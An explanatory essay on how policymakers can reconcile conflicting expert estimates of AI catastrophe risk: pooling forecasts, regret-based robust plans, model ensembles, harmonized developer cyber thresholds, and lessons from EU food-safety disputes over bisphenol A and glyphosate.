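The simplest way to pool the collaboration's final forecasts of catastrophe, 0.12% from the skeptics and 20% from the concerned group, is to take the average, about 10%. Another is to convert each to odds, multiply the odds together and take the square root. This is the geometric mean of the odds:

> √(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.017, a probability of about 1.7%

The average makes sense for someone who thinks one group has the right number and either group is equally likely to have it. The geometric mean of the odds makes sense for someone who thinks both groups missed the same number by similar factors in opposite directions. It corresponds to a probability of 1.7%, with odds about 14 times the skeptics' and about one-fourteenth of the concerned group's.

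The two methods also respond differently when one group changes its mind:

| Estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.012% and 20% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.12% and 40% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when the skeptics' estimates fall tenfold, so in practice the worried group determines it. The geometric mean reflects both groups' estimates, but a single answer of zero makes it zero.

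Averaging methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both groups accept a finding that triples the odds of catastrophe. If they revise their forecasts first and an official then averages the probabilities, the result is about 22%. If the official averages first and then triples the odds, it is about 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 4.9% in either order, which is convenient but doesn't make 4.9% more likely to be correct.

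Neither pooling method works well when experts have different evidence. Suppose two doctors both start from a 10% chance that a patient has a disease, and each sees a different, independent test result that triples the odds. Each doctor now says 25%, so both methods also give 25%. But the two results together raise the odds ninefold, to a probability of 50%. This is a smaller problem for AI experts, who mostly argue over shared public evidence, but it would be more serious if one of them had seen a developer's confidential tests.

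The pooled average also depends on who was invited. The organizers recruited 11 people for each side, so weighting the groups equally reflects their design, not how common each view is. If 90% of experts agreed with the skeptics and 10% with the concerned group, the average across all experts would be about 2%.

These choices can decide a policy. In the earlier example of a $10 billion measure that would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss, the action threshold was 2%, which lies between the two pooled estimates. If the probability of the loss is 10%, the measure gains about $40 billion on average, and if it is 1.7%, the measure loses about $1.5 billion. An official who can't choose between the methods might adopt the measure because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. But that means giving each result some weight, which is a form of averaging.

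### Measures that hold up under both views

Officials can sometimes choose a plan without combining experts' conflicting estimates into one. Analysts at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems, such as long-term water planning, in which experts can't agree on probabilities. They calculate how a proposed plan would perform in many possible futures and identify the conditions under which it fails. Then they revise the plan until it performs acceptably across a wide range of those futures.

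Decision-makers can compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Suppose the government in the $10 billion example has a third option, which is to spend $1 billion on preparations now and impose the full measure, for another $10 billion, only if it sees a clear warning. If a disaster is coming, there is a 90% chance that the warning appears in time, and there are no false alarms. The table gives the average gain in billions of dollars, compared with doing nothing.

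| Plan | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Full measure now | −9.4 | 90 | 9.4 |
| Prepare, then act on a warning | −0.5 | 87.2 | 2.8 |

Preparing is close to the best plan whichever group is right, though it is never the best. But it relies on a warning arriving in time. If that happened in less than about 83% of cases, adopting the full measure now would have the smaller regret. The skeptics and the concerned group could therefore stop debating the probability of catastrophe and investigate how reliable such warnings are, which is easier to study and also matters for if-then triggers.

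However, the result depends on which futures the analysts include. If they add a forecaster who puts the risk at 60%, the largest regret for preparing rises to about $26 billion, and adopting the full measure now looks better. The regret calculation doesn't weight forecasters by plausibility, so adding one person with extreme views can change the recommendation. Analysts still have to decide which views to take seriously.

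### Several risk models at once

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, recommends keeping several risk models instead of searching for the best one. Weather forecasters already combine models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to the models likely to predict well.

Models can produce different estimates from the same inputs. Suppose an attack has four steps and an AI system gives the attacker a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is about 6%. If any attacker who can complete the first step can also complete the rest, the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence with little justification, although a system that helps with one step is likely to help with others. Comparing two models that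 differ only in this assumption would show an official how much the estimate depends on it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement about what to do may matter more than agreement about the size of the risk. Here are two invented models of annual damage from cyberattacks:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual damage | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Prevented by measure A | $0.8 billion | $15 billion |
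| Prevented by measure B | $0.4 billion | $12 billion |
| Prevented by measure C | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |

Both models rank A first, so an official who can afford only one of the three equally expensive measures should choose it. But A may still not be worth buying. At $5 billion a year, it would cost more than it is worth under the first model and much less under the second.

Ensembles are harder to use for AI catastrophes than for the weather. Forecasters learn every day which weather model did best, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, so there is little basis for deciding how much weight to give each model. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the models share, such as leaving out the same scenario. Participants at the workshop observed that many current models cover only some of the ways harm could occur and may therefore underestimate the total risk.

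### A common minimum for developers

AI developers' safety thresholds also conflict. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter limit.

Decision-makers can start by converting the thresholds into one unit. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on the additional harm expected from it. Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm per year and adjust for who can use the model. Under their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber damage. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. Anterola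 and colleagues present these figures as illustrations because many of the inputs are their own guesses and the estimates leave out the benefits of AI for defenders.

Their proposed minimum doesn't depend on those figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six of ten in the more recent of two evaluations. Under its policy, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result didn't trigger any additional safeguards under that policy.

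Zhang mentions that Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release because of cybersecurity concerns, so the company without a threshold was the more cautious of the two. A common minimum might have changed little in April 2026, even though this looks like a clear case for one. It would be more useful if a company later wanted to be less careful, because outsiders could check its model against a published standard.

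Anterola and colleagues want to avoid a rule that one lucky attempt could trigger, so they would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. They do at least require evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance.

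Anterola and colleagues don't propose a numerical threshold for biology. The three leading companies describe their lower thresholds in similar words, but there is too little evidence about the later stages of an attack to turn those words into a measurement. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its threshold. If two companies adopted the same wording but tested models against it differently, their policies would still differ in practice.

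### A legal duty to explain

The European Union legally requires its food-safety agency to follow part of this procedure. Article 30 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to look out for conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of bodies with similar tasks. When it finds one, it must contact the other body, share information and try to resolve the conflict. If the two bodies can't resolve it, they must publish a joint report on the contentious issues, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method.

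The requirement to give reasons comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025), which strengthened the article because conflicting opinions had created uncertainty for businesses and reduced public trust. Agencies were already writing joint reports under the older version. In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, by a factor of 20,000. The European Medicines Agency disagreed, and the two agencies explained why in a joint report, EMA (2023).

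Both agencies accepted that mice exposed to the chemical had more of a certain type of immune cell. EFSA considered this an adverse effect because the wider evidence linked such cells to inflammatory disease. The medicines agency wanted direct evidence that the change caused illness. The agencies also had different purposes. EFSA protects the general population from risks in food over a lifetime, while the medicines agency judges medicines. They concluded that they could not agree on a safe intake.

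The joint report still helps a decision-maker. It shows that nobody disputes the finding in mice, so repeating the experiment would achieve little. It also shows that it would be more useful to study whether the change in mice leads to disease in people. Because the agencies differ on how much proof to require, an official can choose the standard that suits the decision.

The dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is a harder test. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer.

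IARC and regulators disagree about glyphosate, and this can't be fully explained by the common view that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it does so at the doses people encounter. The European Chemicals Agency also assessed the hazard, meaning whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, and found in 2022 that it did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen (Brussels Signal, 2023).

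In a fact sheet, EFSA (2015) offered a better explanation, based on scope. Farmers spray glyphosate mixed with other ingredients. EFSA gave more weight to studies of glyphosate alone, and it thought the other ingredients probably caused the genetic damage seen with some mixtures. It said the distinction between glyphosate and these mixtures "mainly explains" why it and IARC weighed the data differently. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) adds that the European assessment used evidence that IARC had not. *Glyphosate Use, Toxicity and Occurrence in Food*, a 2021 review, lists three possible causes of the disagreement: which studies were included, how they were analysed and how ambiguous results were interpreted.

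EFSA put the explanation to practical use by proposing that national authorities examine each commercial mixture separately, including its potential for genetic damage. This would be sensible whether IARC or EFSA was right about glyphosate itself, so it is the kind of measure people look for in robust decision-making.

But the explanation didn't end the dispute. EFSA's 2023 reassessment produced a report of about 11,000 pages, more than twice the usual length. In June 2025 the European Commission asked EFSA and the chemicals agency to evaluate new findings on cancer from the Global Glyphosate Study. The agencies discussed the findings with the Ramazzini Institute that December, according to EFSA. The explanation carried limited authority, perhaps partly because it came from one side. Tarazona and colleagues worked for EFSA and its German counterpart. Article 30 as it stood in 2015 required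 joint documents only with EU and national bodies, and EU law can't compel an agency of the World Health Organization to write one.

A similar duty could work for public institutes that assess AI, which often face the same questions. For example, the National Academies committee and RAND could have written a short joint statement explaining that they had studied different systems and identifying where they still disagreed about laboratory skill. The glyphosate case suggests that such a statement would help officials choose measures, even if neither side changed its conclusion.

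Article 7 of the law also lets authorities take provisional measures while a dispute continues, if they have identified a possible harm but remain uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. In cases of serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission new studies to check the evidence behind an assessment.

### What harmonizing can hide

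Critics of harmonization worry that it will suppress dissent that later turns out to be right. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), who study ESG ratings, share this concern. They oppose standardizing the ratings because it would make an imperfect measure permanent, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage people from improving it. They also find that the existing ratings, although they conflict, contain useful information, especially about stock returns.

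Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe liked the idea of an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on many independent models. But they noted that the IPCC's reliance on consensus exposes it to pressure from governments, and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to press for reassuring conclusions about AI.

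An official who sees only a pooled estimate also can't tell whether the experts agreed. If two experts both say 10%, their average is 10%, but if one says 0.12% and the other says 20%, their average is also about 10%. In the second case at least one expert is badly wrong, and finding out which could be very useful.

Sharing a test is also risky because everyone who uses it will miss the same things. Suppose a test fails to detect one dangerous model in ten. If every institute uses it, one dangerous model in ten gets past them all. If two institutes use independent tests that are equally good, only one in a hundred gets past both. However, using two tests produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, the two together will flag almost 10%.

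The objection is much stronger against requiring assessors to reach the same answer than against requiring them to state which question they answered. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) makes a similar distinction for company ratings. He favors standard rules for what companies disclose but warns that regulating how analysts interpret those disclosures could hold back innovation. For AI, governments could require developers to report test conditions, baselines and safeguards in a common format, while leaving institutes free to disagree about what the results mean.

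EU food law also requires EFSA's scientific panels, which decide by majority, to record minority opinions, and requires EFSA to publish them with the final assessment. An official who reads a minority opinion learns which assumption the dissenters rejected and can check whether the decision depends on it.
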